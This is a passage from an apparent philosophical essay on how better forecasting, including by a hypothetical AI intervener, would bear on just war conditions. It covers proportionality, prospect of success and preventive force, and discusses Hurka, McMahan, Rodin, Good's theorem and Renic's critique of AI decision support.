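Foresight also affects proportionality, because it adds later effects, good or bad, to the calculation. But on Hurka's account nearly every kind of harm counts against a war, while only some kinds of benefit count for it, so adding effects is more likely to weaken the case for war than to strengthen it.

His examples of benefits that don't count include the pleasure of soldiers who are bored with training, advances in science and great works of art. A war might also end a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but economic growth can't justify killing people. Economic damage, however, does count against a war. Few harms are irrelevant in the way many benefits are, though *Proportionality and Necessity* gives one example, the sadness of an aggressor's citizens at their defeat.

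The benefits that count are mainly those of achieving the just cause. Once there is a just cause, Hurka also allows some aims that couldn't justify a war on their own, such as disarming an aggressor, deterring others and ending lesser abuses. Economic benefits may count too if they come from achieving the just cause, but not if they come only from the means used to achieve it. If Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's and driven up the world price, Hurka thinks preventing the economic damage would have been a reason to fight him, but creating jobs by building the weapons would not have been.

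In the example, bombing passes the proportionality test on what states can foresee, because it saves 80,000 people on average against a weighted harm of 70,000. Suppose a better forecaster can also see that the intervention will scatter weapons across the region, and that over the next few years militias will use them to kill 8,000 people who would otherwise have lived. The intervener doesn't kill these people itself, so their deaths should perhaps count for less than seven each. If they count for two each, they raise the weighted harm by 16,000 to 86,000, which is more than the 80,000 people saved, and the intervention fails the test.

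The forecaster also foresees that military spending will speed up economic growth, which will pay for clinics that save 30,000 lives. Hurka's account doesn't count these lives, because a side effect of the means saves them, so the result is still 80,000 against 86,000. If they did count, the intervention would pass easily, with 110,000 against 86,000, and would look much better than it did to the states.

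A state that couldn't have foreseen the militias' killings may therefore carry out an intervention that is forbidden to the better forecaster, even if both have the same plan and chance of success. With the later deaths included, the forecaster would need a chance of success above 0.86.

Better foresight can also strengthen the case for force, even on Hurka's account. He sets no limit on how remote a relevant benefit can be, so if a war will deter other wars a century from now, that counts in its favour. If the forecaster foresees that stopping this regime will deter a neighbouring one from a massacre of its own, and that this will save more than 6,000 people on average, the intervention passes again. Hurka's restrictions make it more likely, but not certain, that a newly discovered effect will count against the intervention.

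The restrictions are also open to dispute. In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), McMahan accepts that some benefits can't count. An aggressor's victory, for example, may be good for the aggressor, but it clearly can't make up for what it does to the victims. But his later chapter on morality and law allows that good effects outside the just cause, even mere side effects, may offset some of the harm to innocent people. Anyone who extends this to the clinics could approve the intervention. The decision would then depend heavily on which philosopher's account the intervener had adopted, and better forecasts would not settle the question.

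On McMahan's view, foresight could also rule out an intervention that is both proportionate and necessary. *Proportionate Defense* describes a state that can either fight a humanitarian war that prevents 10,000 killings or use the same resources to wipe out a disease and save 100,000 people. The disease doesn't count against the war's proportionality, because the war doesn't cause it. It doesn't affect necessity either, because necessity compares different means to the same end. McMahan still thinks the war is arguably wrong, and that if it is, just war theory needs a new principle for such cases. Hurka, by contrast, understands last resort in a way that doesn't make the Gulf War wrong merely because the money could have done more good as aid to Africa. If McMahan is right, an intervener that could predict the results of every use of its budget would probably have to give up many wars that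 a state could fight.

### When other people do the later killing

An intervener might reply that the militias are responsible for the 8,000 later deaths. Nobody forced them to kill, so their crimes shouldn't make it impermissible to stop a massacre.

Hurka considers what would follow if another person's wrongdoing always removed our responsibility. Proportionality would then hardly limit a just war, because an unjust enemy does wrong by resisting and every death could be blamed on the enemy. NATO would have been permitted to defend Czechoslovakia in 1968 even if it had known that the Soviet Union would respond with nuclear weapons, which Hurka finds very hard to accept. But it also seems wrong to count every death in full regardless of who chose it. If suicide bombers will respond to a just war by blowing themselves up, their own deaths are surely not a reason against fighting it.

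Between these extremes, a view can reduce the weight of such deaths without removing it, or reduce it only in certain cases. One version discounts deaths when the person who dies is the wrongdoer, or when the wrongdoing only enlarges an existing harm rather than starting a new chain of events. One of Hurka's examples of the second case is the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1991. It killed around 2,000 civilians at first, but many more died later, especially because the bombs had damaged water filtration plants. The Iraqi government could have saved some of them by repairing the plants faster. On this version the coalition can discount those deaths, but NATO couldn't have discounted the deaths from a nuclear war over Czechoslovakia, because a Soviet nuclear attack would have been a new source of harm.

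The militias' killings in the example are also a new source of harm, so this version would not discount them. Other versions would discount them by different amounts, and the verdict in the example depends on how large the discount is.

| Weight of each later death | Total weighted harm | Result against 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70,000 | passes |
| 1 | 78,000 | passes |
| 2 | 86,000 | fails |
| 7 | 126,000 | fails |

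The intervention fails at any weight above 1.25. It therefore fails even at a weight of two, which is already a large discount from seven, so someone who thinks the militias merely share the responsibility should still reject it. Approving it requires the view that the militias' choices remove most of the intervener's responsibility.

Hurka doesn't choose between the views and finds no general argument that settles the matter. *Proportionality and Necessity* gives reasons on both sides. On one side, we should take the world as we find it, and if our act will kill civilians, that matters far more than exactly why it will. On the other, wrongdoers shouldn't be protected by their own bad character, as they would be if we had to hold back because they were likely to respond with atrocities. Hurka also warns against treating responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided. A death can be entirely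 the fault of both the militia and the intervener, so blaming the militia more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the intervener less.

The reply is weaker for interveners than for countries under attack. Hurka imagines a country that defends itself against its eastern neighbour, knowing this will start an arms race and eventually a war among the countries to its west. He thinks the country is still permitted to defend itself. But he finds the objection that a war will cause more violence in the region "much more persuasive" when a third party is deciding whether to intervene.

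Precise foresight weakens it further, because someone who knows where and when the militias will attack can often do something to stop them. Suppose the intervener could secure the regime's arms depots and so prevent 5,000 of the 8,000 later deaths. The remaining 3,000 would add only 6,000 to the weighted harm, bringing it to 76,000, and the intervention would pass. The intervener can therefore use the forecast that ruled out the original plan to repair it. An intervener that knew this and left the depots unguarded could hardly put all the blame on the militias.

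### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even an excellent forecaster would miss most of the consequences of a war. The philosopher James Lenman used this fact in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument. Many important actions affect which people will come to exist, and many trivial ones help to cause actions that do. Those people affect others in turn, so the consequences keep spreading in ways that nobody can trace, and the ones we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". A war clearly affects who comes to exist, because it changes who meets whom and when they have children, and any of those children might grow up to start or prevent another war.

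The usual answer is that unknown effects cancel out. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes simple from complex cases. In a simple case, we have no reason to expect the unknown effects of one choice to be better than those of another. The intervention might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might staying out, and we can treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Greaves defends this reasoning against Lenman. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay that shares the title of Lenman's paper, likewise argues that enormous but invisible stakes do not change ordinary judgements of expected value.

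Lenman raised the problem against consequentialism, but it may be worse for just war theory, because the usual answer depends on counting good and bad effects equally. Suppose the unknown effects of an intervention include, on average, a million deaths caused and a million prevented. For a consequentialist, these cancel out. But if the deaths caused count double and most of the deaths prevented don't count at all, the weighted harm is two million, far more than the 80,000 lives the intervention was expected to save. Every intervention would then be disproportionate, even one that stopped the Rwandan genocide, though Hurka considers such an intervention undeniably proportionate.

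To avoid this, a just war theorist can give extra weight only to harms the intervener can identify from its evidence, and let the rest cancel. This fits the evidence-relative view but has an odd consequence. Suppose a forecaster discovers that the original intervention, without the militias, would lead to 6,000 later deaths and prevent 6,000 others through economic growth. The discovery doesn't change the expected number of deaths. But the 6,000 deaths now count double and the lives saved don't count, so the weighted harm rises from 70,000 to 82,000 and the intervention is no longer permissible.

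Partial foresight can also turn a simple case into a complex one. In Greaves's complex cases, we have some reasons to expect good later effects and others to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. A state with no idea what an intervention will do to the region in ten years may reasonably ignore the question. A better forecaster might see that a neighbouring government will probably fall, which could start a civil war or end a dictatorship. The forecaster can no longer assume that the later effects cancel out, but doesn't know enough to add them up. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

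Burch-Brown is more optimistic, arguing in *Clues for Consequentialists* that we can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when we can't trace the effects of a single act. An intervener could follow such a pattern if it knew one, but finding one takes a long record, which past interventions don't provide.

An intervener with partial foresight needs to know how far ahead its forecasts are reliable. Suppose its forecasts of later deaths are well calibrated for two years but little better than guesses after that. If it treats its guesses about the third year as knowledge, it may refuse to stop a massacre because of 8,000 deaths that it has no good reason to expect.

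## Rules that correct for overconfidence: how better foresight could loosen the limits

Some limits on force may exist partly because the people who use it are bad at predicting its results. An intervener that predicted them well might then be permitted to use force in ways that states may not. The clearest argument of this kind concerns the killing of civilians.

### A ban that rests on bad judgement

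The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians but allow an attack on a military target that will kill civilians nearby, as long as the deaths aren't excessive. Philosophers usually defend this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Jonathan Bennett raised a well-known difficulty for the doctrine. A bomber who wants to terrify a country into surrendering only needs everyone to believe its civilians are dead until the war ends, so perhaps he doesn't intend their deaths either. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Bennett.

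Benbaji and Burri (2019), in *Civilian Immunity Without the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defend the ban on targeting civilians in another way. They assume that only people's welfare matters and that agents should aim for the best expected result. They argue that if agents are overconfident, it makes sense to forbid them to target civilians while letting them cause some civilian deaths as a side effect. By overconfidence they mean overestimation, such as expecting one's plans to work better than they will. They consider only combatants with a just cause.

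Planners' overconfidence could support a flat ban on bombing cities. Suppose planners are considering bombing a city, deliberately killing 75,000 civilians, to break the enemy's will to fight. If it works, it will save 100,000 other people. They put the chance of success at 90 percent, so they expect to save 90,000 people, a net gain of 15,000. But if things they call 90 percent likely happen only 57 percent of the time, as in Friedman's survey, the bombing saves 57,000 on average, a net loss of 18,000 that a ban would avoid.

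Planners also overrate attacks on military targets, so the argument needs a reason to restrict those attacks less. One plausible reason is that killing civilians helps only indirectly, by changing what other people are willing to endure, and planners can fool themselves about that more easily than about whether tanks can cross a bombed bridge. The historical evidence is mixed: Benbaji and Burri cite influential studies by Robert Pape and Max Abrahms that found targeting civilians ineffective, and others by Alexander Downes and Jason Lyall that found it sometimes works. The more often it works, the more often the ban blocks attacks that would have been justified if only welfare mattered.

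Without a ban, the planners could still reach the same answer by lowering their estimate from 0.9 to 0.57. But they would be correcting for their own bias, and they may well decide that this time 0.9 is right.

### What is left for an agent without the bias

Suppose an intervener is well calibrated, so that when it assigns a probability of 0.9, it is right nine times in ten. Bombing the city would save 15,000 more people than it killed, and if only welfare mattered, the intervener would have no reason to hold back. Benbaji and Burri's argument is about "ordinary" agents, who are prone to bias, so it doesn't by itself give an unbiased intervener a reason not to bomb the city.

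The obvious objection is that civilians have a right not to be killed, whether or not their killers can forecast. On Hurka's account, deaths that an intervener intends count much more than deaths it prevents. At a weight of ten, the 75,000 deaths count as 750,000, so the bombing would be wrong even if it were certain to work. Some theorists say we may treat all soldiers as legitimate targets because everyone is better off under such a convention. McMahan rejects this in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, partly because it makes a person's moral status depend on outside circumstances. A civilian's moral status would also depend on outside circumstances if her protection depended on her attacker's psychology.

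Benbaji (2017), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, finds a similar weakness in one of Seth Lazar's arguments for the ban, which is that killing civilians is especially risky because they are more likely than soldiers to be innocent. Benbaji objects that this argument doesn't protect civilians as robustly as Lazar promises. It would presumably protect them even less from someone who could tell exactly who was innocent.

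The ban may have both justifications, in which case better judgement removes only one. The same could be true of proportionality. Someone might count each death an intervention causes as equal to seven it prevents, partly out of respect for rights and partly out of distrust of forecasts. If rights alone supported a weight of four, an intervener with trustworthy forecasts would need a chance of success above 0.4 instead of 0.7. If an official's estimate has already been cut from 0.9 to 0.57, applying a weight that also allows for his overconfidence would wrongly correct for it twice. Hurka bases none of the extra weight on error, so on his view better forecasts would not reduce it.

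One can accept the exemption in principle and still refuse to grant it in practice, because overconfident agents would claim it too. They don't know they are overconfident, and in Friedman's survey the most certain officials tended to have the worst scores. In the bombing example, exempting one well-calibrated intervener gains 15,000 lives, while exempting one overconfident intervener loses 18,000.

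Lawyers and philosophers have long had this worry about attacking first. Cook's (2010) book review *Preemption* explains that international law has defined anticipatory self-defence very narrowly for fear that states would interpret it permissively. McMahan thinks that perhaps the most compelling objection to preventive war, or war against a possible future attack, is that almost any aggressor could use prevention as a pretext. States that feared such a war would also have more reason to strike first. Sincere leaders are also a problem. *Les justifications de la guerre preventive et leurs impasses* (2015) quotes Abraham Lincoln, who in 1848 imagined telling a president that he saw no likelihood of a British invasion. The president would tell Lincoln to be quiet, because he could see it even if Lincoln couldn't.

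David Rodin is more cautious about arguments of this type. In a 2026 interview with Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, Rodin agreed that a rule allowing preventive war sounds destabilising. But he said we have little good evidence about the long-run effects of such rules, and that one can make persuasive arguments on the other side.

The worry is mainly about agents who exempt themselves. It is weaker if others grant the exemption after checking the agent's record, which is roughly what Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's proposed institution for preventive force would do.

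### Sorting ten crises

A good forecaster can also gain permission to intervene in more cases without any exemption, by telling promising cases from hopeless ones. Suppose there are ten crises like the one in the running example, where an intervention kills 10,000 civilians to save 100,000 people and is permitted only if its chance of success is above 0.7.

Suppose states face ten crises and know only that 40% of interventions in such crises succeed. That chance is too low to permit intervention in any of them. A better forecaster finds that intervention has an 85% chance of success in four of the crises and a 10% chance in the other six. The average is still 40%, but the forecaster is permitted to intervene in the four.

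If intervention in ten crises has an average chance of success of 0.8, states may intervene in all ten. The better forecaster finds that the chance is 0.95 in eight of them and only 0.2 in the other two, so it has to stay out of those two.

| | Interventions | Saved, on average | Killed | Gain after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0.4, unsorted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average 0.4, sorted | 4 | 340,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
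| Average 0.8, unsorted | 10 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average 0.8, sorted | 8 | 760,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |

The forecaster does better in both sets, by acting more often in one and less often in the other. Whether better forecasts would lead to more interventions overall therefore depends on how promising intervention is in the average crisis, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

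In the second set, the better forecaster saves 40,000 fewer people but also kills 20,000 fewer. This counts as an improvement only because of the weight of seven. Someone who counted all deaths equally would intervene whenever the chance was above 0.1. She would intervene in all ten crises with or without the forecasts, so they would have no value to her.

Officials who sort crises badly can do worse than if they followed a rule of staying out of all of them. Suppose they pick out four of the first ten crises and give each a 0.8 chance, but such forecasts come true only 55 percent of the time. They would lose 15,000 on each intervention after weighting, or 60,000 in all, which is as much as the good forecaster gains.

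### Why free information helps

The forecaster's gains illustrate a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent does at least as well, on average, by gathering free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

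In symbols, let r be a report the agent might receive, a an act, and EV(a | r) the expected value of that act given the report. Then

Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ EV(a | r) ≥ maxₐ EV(a).

The right side is the value of the best single act chosen without the report. On the left, Σ adds up the value of the best act for each report, weighted by how likely that report is. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could ignore the report and choose the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can pick the best tax system for each state gets at least as much of whatever it wants as one that must use the same system everywhere.

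The report is "0.85" in four of the first ten crises and "0.1" in the other six. Intervening after the good report gains 15,000, and staying out after the bad one gains nothing, so the left side is 0.4 × 15,000, an average gain of 6,000 per crisis. The right side is zero because the best an agent can do without the report is stay out.

The theorem compares having a forecast with having none. Choosing between two forecasters is harder. Around 1950 another statistician, David Blackwell, showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their values, exactly when the second source's reports amount to a garbled version of the first's. For many pairs of forecasters, neither's reports are a garbled version of the other's. Suppose forecaster A sorts the first ten crises as before, giving four a 0.85 chance of success and six a 0.1 chance. Forecaster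 B identifies two that are certain to succeed and gives the other eight a 0.25 chance. Both are calibrated. A has the better Brier score, 0.105 against 0.15, but which is more useful depends on the weight given to deaths caused.

| Weight of each death caused | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 8 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

An intervener that weighs harms at eight should prefer B despite its worse score. So ranking forecasters by accuracy doesn't determine which one an intervener should use, unless one is better in Blackwell's sense.

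### When it doesn't help

Good's theorem has several assumptions, and the one that fails most often in war is that nothing is lost while gathering information, because a forecast takes time. In the four promising crises, if more than about 17,600 of the 100,000 people die while the forecaster is still collecting data, an intervention with a 0.85 chance of success can no longer save enough of the rest. The theorem also assumes that gathering the information doesn't affect whatever decides success. Drones over a capital may reveal a regime's plans, but they may also make the regime act sooner.

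Ahmed and Salow describe two less obvious failures. One involves an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes fairly confident that the number is even, and she is wrong. When the number is even, she becomes fairly confident that it is odd. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that wins a dollar, she will always buy the losing bet after looking, so she would do better not to look. She goes wrong because she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. A general may well have the same trouble with his sense of a situation, but when a forecasting system prints "0.85", its users at least know exactly what it printed.

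The theorem can also fail for people who care about risk in ways that standard theory calls irrational. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Suppose a random number from 1 to 100 decides the prizes. In each pair, the riskier option pays nothing on 1 and $5 million on 2 to 11, the safer option pays $1 million on 1 to 11, and both pay the same on higher numbers. Now suppose someone with both preferences can learn for free, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so she can't keep preferring the risky option in one and the safe option in the other. In at least one of them, the information makes her willing to take the option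 she now rejects. An intervener similarly averse to small chances of disaster might have reason to refuse free forecasts, if such caution is rational at all. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, such as an intervener that can only put its chance of success somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with advice that avoids both problems. They recommend making your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. This doesn't require knowing the answer. For example, a commander could order a missile to turn away if its sensors detect a school bus, and never learn whether there was one.

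The theorem also assumes that the agent's values stay the same when its evidence changes. The earlier proposal to give extra weight only to harms that the intervener can identify violates this assumption. Under that proposal, discovering equal numbers of later deaths and lives saved could make an intervention impermissible. An intervener that expected such a discovery would do better, by its own standard, to avoid making it, which seems a good reason to doubt the proposal.

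### Comparing expected harm with expected good

All these calculations multiply each possible result by its probability, then compare expected harm with expected good. Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, argues that this method is too simple and begins to develop a more sophisticated one. Philosophers often write as though defenders knew everything about the threat and their options, and comparing expected values is the natural first step in dropping that assumption.

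Two hypothetical cases, neither of them Tomlin's, show where the simple comparison might go wrong. In one, an air strike will kill 2,000 soldiers outside a village. There is a 0.5 chance that they are about to massacre its 15,000 inhabitants, and a 0.5 chance that they are on an exercise. Suppose their deaths count for nothing if they are attackers, but ten times each if they are on an exercise, because the strike would then deliberately kill people who have done nothing wrong. On average the strike saves 7,500 people, against a weighted harm of 10,000, so it is disproportionate. A planner who treated the soldiers as certain attackers would put the harm at zero and approve the strike. The mistake is to settle the weight of the deaths before asking whether the threat is real. The simple comparison still works here if the planner works out each possibility separately. At a 0.9 chance that the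 massacre is real, the strike saves an average of 13,500 people against a weighted harm of 2,000, so a better forecast changes both sides of the comparison.

The other case is harder to repair. A regime will kill 100,000 of a region's million people, and an intervention with a 0.6 chance of success will kill 10,000 of the same million. Nobody knows who will die in either case. On the simple comparison with a weight of seven, the intervention is disproportionate. But it lowers each inhabitant's risk of death from 10 percent to about 5 percent (1 percent from the intervention and 4 percent from the regime if the intervention fails), so all the inhabitants might reasonably want it. If the 10,000 are instead the people who live next to the regime's bases, the totals are the same, but those people have strong reason to object.

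If an intervener can predict which 10,000 people will die, it can no longer tell every inhabitant that the intervention is in their interest. But it could warn those people to leave, and because it could, it would be obliged to.

### Whether imminence stands in for certainty

Better foresight might also loosen the limit on how early an intervener may act. Just war theorists usually distinguish pre-emptive war, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive war, against one that is further off, and many accept only the first. *The Responsibility to Protect* similarly allows intervention before atrocities start only if they are imminently likely.

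Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, thinks certainty is what matters and imminence is only a rough sign of it. He compares a country that has a 5 percent chance of being attacked in three days with one that has a 95 percent chance of being attacked in ten years. Each can repel the attack only by striking now. A test based on imminence permits the first strike and forbids the second, and Vergara thinks both answers are wrong. He suggests that theorists have succumbed to what Derek Parfit called the "bias towards the near", the habit of caring less about what is further off. Distant events are usually less certain, but distance alone is no reason to ignore the ones that aren't.

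Vergara leaves open how certain a threat has to be. There may be no single figure, because the required chance depends on what is at stake, as in the example. It should also be higher when the targets have done nothing wrong, because they keep their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a widespread intuition that anyone who harms such people as the lesser evil owes them compensation. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject a fixed threshold for attacks within a war, because they think it neither matches what armed forces do nor strikes the right balance.

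Vergara's argument implies that an intervener that could see ten years ahead would be permitted to use force much earlier than states are, but it stipulates that the country must strike now or never. An intervener that knew about a massacre ten years in advance would nearly always have other options, such as sanctions, bribes, or helping people to leave, and necessity would require it to use them. It could rarely justify killing anyone that early, however certain it was.

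### Harming people for what they haven't begun

Rodin agrees that time matters less than it seems. He imagines an attacker who sets off a machine that will kill its victim in a year. The victim may use force now if that is the only chance to stop it. But Rodin thinks certainty about a future attack isn't enough to justify force. In the film *Minority Report*, clairvoyants see future crimes infallibly, and the police arrest people who haven't yet formed any intention to commit them. Rodin thinks the arrests wrong these people, because a person keeps the right not to be attacked until he has taken a wrongful step he is responsible for.

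In his more domestic example, a man is having an affair with the wife of someone violent and jealous. The man watches the husband look through papers that include a letter about the affair, and knows almost for certain that the husband will try to kill him once he finds it. The man still may not kill the husband, who is so far only reading. McMahan's *Comment on Striking First* quotes a similar view from Grotius, in the seventeenth century, that one may prevent a distant act of violence only indirectly, by punishing a crime that someone has already begun.

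McMahan thinks that merely intending a murder can make someone liable to defensive killing, meaning that he loses his right not to be killed if killing him is necessary to prevent the murder. Even seriously considering a murder may be enough. Suppose this raises the victim's risk from almost nothing to 10 percent, and the only chance to act is now. McMahan asks why the innocent person should bear that risk instead of the one who created it. He thinks such cases have little practical importance, because nobody can detect an intention alone and there are usually gentler ways to prevent the murder. An intervener with much better foresight might detect the intention, but it would probably also find a gentler way.

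Most of the people killed in a preventive attack would be soldiers, who may know nothing about the crime their leaders planned. McMahan argues that these soldiers can be liable if they chose to join the army and would probably obey an order to fight an unjust war. A high risk that someone will do wrong doesn't make them liable unless an earlier choice of theirs helped to create that risk. Whether soldiers would obey has to be predicted, so if an intervener could tell that one battalion would carry out a massacre and another would refuse, only the first would be liable, even if the soldiers in both had joined for the same reasons.

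Killing soldiers who aren't liable might still be justified as the lesser evil. McMahan doubts that this could often justify a preventive war. The deaths the war causes are almost certain, while those it prevents are speculative and must be discounted, so only a nearly apocalyptic threat would be large enough. But the discount shrinks as forecasts improve. Suppose killing 2,000 innocent conscripts in their barracks is the only way to prevent the murder of 100,000 people, and would certainly work. If each conscript's death counts ten times as much as a death prevented, the killings count as 20,000 deaths. A state that puts the chance of the massacre at 0.1 expects an attack to save 10,000 people, so it may not attack. An intervener that knows the chance is 0.9 expects to save 90,000, so it may attack, unless the conscripts' rights forbid this however many people it would save. The attack would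 still wrong the conscripts, and some philosophers think they would be entitled to fight back.

Rodin sees a further difficulty for anyone who makes a policy of acting early. If announcing an intention to attack and preparing to do so is enough to make a country liable to attack, then a country that publishes a doctrine of preventive war makes itself liable, and its enemies may strike first. He calls this the conspiracy paradox. When Gildea suggested that it doesn't apply to the side with good intentions, Rodin answered that both sides in such conflicts can usually claim good intentions. An intervener that announced it would use force against future atrocities would face the same claim from every regime it might attack. Only an innocent regime could make the claim honestly, but anyone without the intervener's forecasts would be unable to tell it from a regime planning a massacre.

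## Renic's objection that success in war cannot be left to prediction

The calculations so far assume that an intervention has a chance of success that a good enough forecaster could estimate. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, thinks AI is more likely to distort states' understanding of that chance than to improve it. His article is the closest published treatment of AI and the prospect-of-success condition, but it discusses only decision-support systems, which advise human leaders, and not an AI that decides for itself to use force.

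The article belongs to the second of two collections on the subject edited by the political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller. Their *AI and the Decision to Go to War* introduced the first in 2024. The second opens with their *Computer says, “war”* (2026), which limits the discussion to existing technology, so we can only infer whether the contributors' objections would apply to a far better forecaster.

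### Wrong answers

Renic admits that people have a dismal record of deciding when to fight. Leaders have started reckless wars out of revenge, fear and frustration, and a machine has no grievances. But he doubts that AI would do better. A system trained on biased data repeats the bias or makes it worse, and language models sometimes invent facts. AI errors may be as bad as human ones, and harder to find because nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

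Bias and fabrication matter here because they make forecasts less accurate, and scoring a system's past forecasts measures its accuracy whatever caused the errors. Despite both faults, the best AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions by the summer of 2026. Erskine and Miller make the broader complaint that language models don't seek the truth at all and "always make things up". Even if they are right, a well-calibrated system is useful to someone deciding whether to intervene.

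Opacity is a separate problem, since an accurate system can still be impossible to question. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, a legal article on self-defence, Roscini (2026) argues that a state couldn't rely on a bare statement that an attack is 90 percent likely, and that the system would at least have to give its grounds.

Renic also doubts that past wars can be a guide, because wars differ too much. What counts as success varies between wars and even within one. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, had the same worry about precedents, though they also thought machine learning could make decisions about force more accurate. Roscini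 adds that there are few cases to learn from. States have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, whereas the software American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend can draw on a great many defendants.

Renic's argument combines two difficulties, disagreement about what success means and a shortage of comparable wars. The disagreement prevents a forecast only until someone chooses a meaning. For example, anyone can give a probability that Ukraine's government will still control Kyiv in a year, and later score it. The shortage of comparable wars is a more serious obstacle, especially for predicting what an intervention would change, and more computing power won't supply the missing cases. But good forecasters often answer questions without close precedents by combining evidence from several kinds of case, though how well this works for wars has to be tested.

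Renic also points to factors that are hard to measure, such as morale, will and luck. One popular ranking compares 145 armed forces by their equipment, finances, geography and natural resources. AI could handle such figures well, but he warns that leaders who considered only these figures would judge their prospects even less accurately than they do now.

Will is hard to measure, but it has visible signs, such as whether conscripts report for duty and whether surrounded units keep fighting. Many experts misjudged the Ukrainians' will in 2022, and a forecaster who read the signs better would have made better predictions. No one can observe luck in advance, which is one reason to give probabilities. If an intervention will work unless there is a storm, and the chance of a storm is 40 percent, a forecaster who knows everything except the weather should put the chance of success at 0.6. The running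 example requires a chance above 0.7, so luck alone would rule the intervention out. A forecaster can therefore take full account of luck and still give a useful answer. Renic's fear of false confidence applies to a forecaster who ignores luck, and scoring would reveal that forecaster's overconfidence.

### Vietnam and the wrong questions

Renic is more worried that AI will lead people away from the right questions. He cites the political theorist Cian O'Driscoll's complaint that the prospect-of-success condition takes the meaning of success for granted. Renic thinks AI could make this worse by encouraging leaders to treat war as an engineering problem.

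His main historical example is Vietnam. American leaders believed the war would follow a formula and that they could control it. They relied on statistics that were often irrelevant or inaccurate, dismissed Vietnamese history and culture, and measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Renic thinks no technology could have turned the war into a victory. In his view, the United States needed more modest plans for the region and more concern for the rights and dignity of the Vietnamese.

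Part of the American failure was bad forecasting. Renic quotes William O'Brien, who wrote in 1981 that the Americans had underestimated the will and staying power of the North Vietnamese and the Vietcong. A good forecaster, asked whether another 50,000 enemy dead would make Hanoi give up, might have said that it probably wouldn't. But leaders who asked only how many enemy soldiers a campaign would kill would never have heard that answer. Perfect forecasts of the body count might even have prolonged the war by assuring them that the strategy was working. Vietnam therefore supports Renic's claim that accuracy doesn't help when the question is badly chosen, but a better forecaster could still have helped if someone had asked it a better question.

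The same is true of his second example, the 2011 intervention in Libya. He imagines an AI system advising NATO and thinks it would have confirmed that a swift victory was certain. That forecast would have been correct, but NATO also needed to know whether the country would hold together afterwards.

Some of Renic's questions cannot be answered by forecasting. He holds that what a just peace is, and what should be sacrificed for it, are moral and political questions. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows the results of two plans, each of which would kill 5,000 civilians. The first would save 100,000 people, net of deaths in later fighting, but leave the country divided among militias for ten years. The second would save 80,000 and leave a working government. Both are clearly proportionate, even if each death caused counts as much as seven prevented. Choosing the second means saving 20,000 fewer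 people in exchange for ten years of orderly government, and knowing the future perfectly doesn't settle whether that is right.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which means filling in missing information, from judgement, which means deciding what is valuable. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, human judgement becomes more important. They expect machines to do best at tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics, and people to do best at strategy and command, where data are sparse and goals are disputed. An intervener with excellent foresight would have solved the problem of prediction, but people could dispute its goals as much as before.

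This problem is harder for an AI intervener than for the advisers Renic has in mind. Roscini distinguishes predictive systems, which estimate what will happen, from prescriptive ones, which recommend an action. An adviser can stop at prediction and let elected leaders decide what the results are worth. An intervener can't choose between the two plans without some view of how many lives ten years of orderly government is worth. If the intervener is an AI, either its designers have decided this in advance or the AI decides it.

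Renic would probably also object to the arithmetic. He wants just war theory to remain an open-ended discussion, and he criticises philosophers who derive explicit answers from far-fetched cases because he thinks this can reduce it to box-ticking. But a government has to decide while people are dying, and staying out is also a decision. Stating a weight of seven at least lets critics see the moral assumption and reject it, which was much harder with the body counts in Vietnam.

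### Whether stopping a massacre is a definite aim

Much of Renic's argument depends on how vague "victory" is. As he notes, it has meant destroying armies, capturing cities, restoring deterrence and turning enemies into allies. A humanitarian intervener has the more definite aim of stopping the killing. *The Responsibility to Protect* defines success roughly this way, and investigators can estimate deaths month by month.

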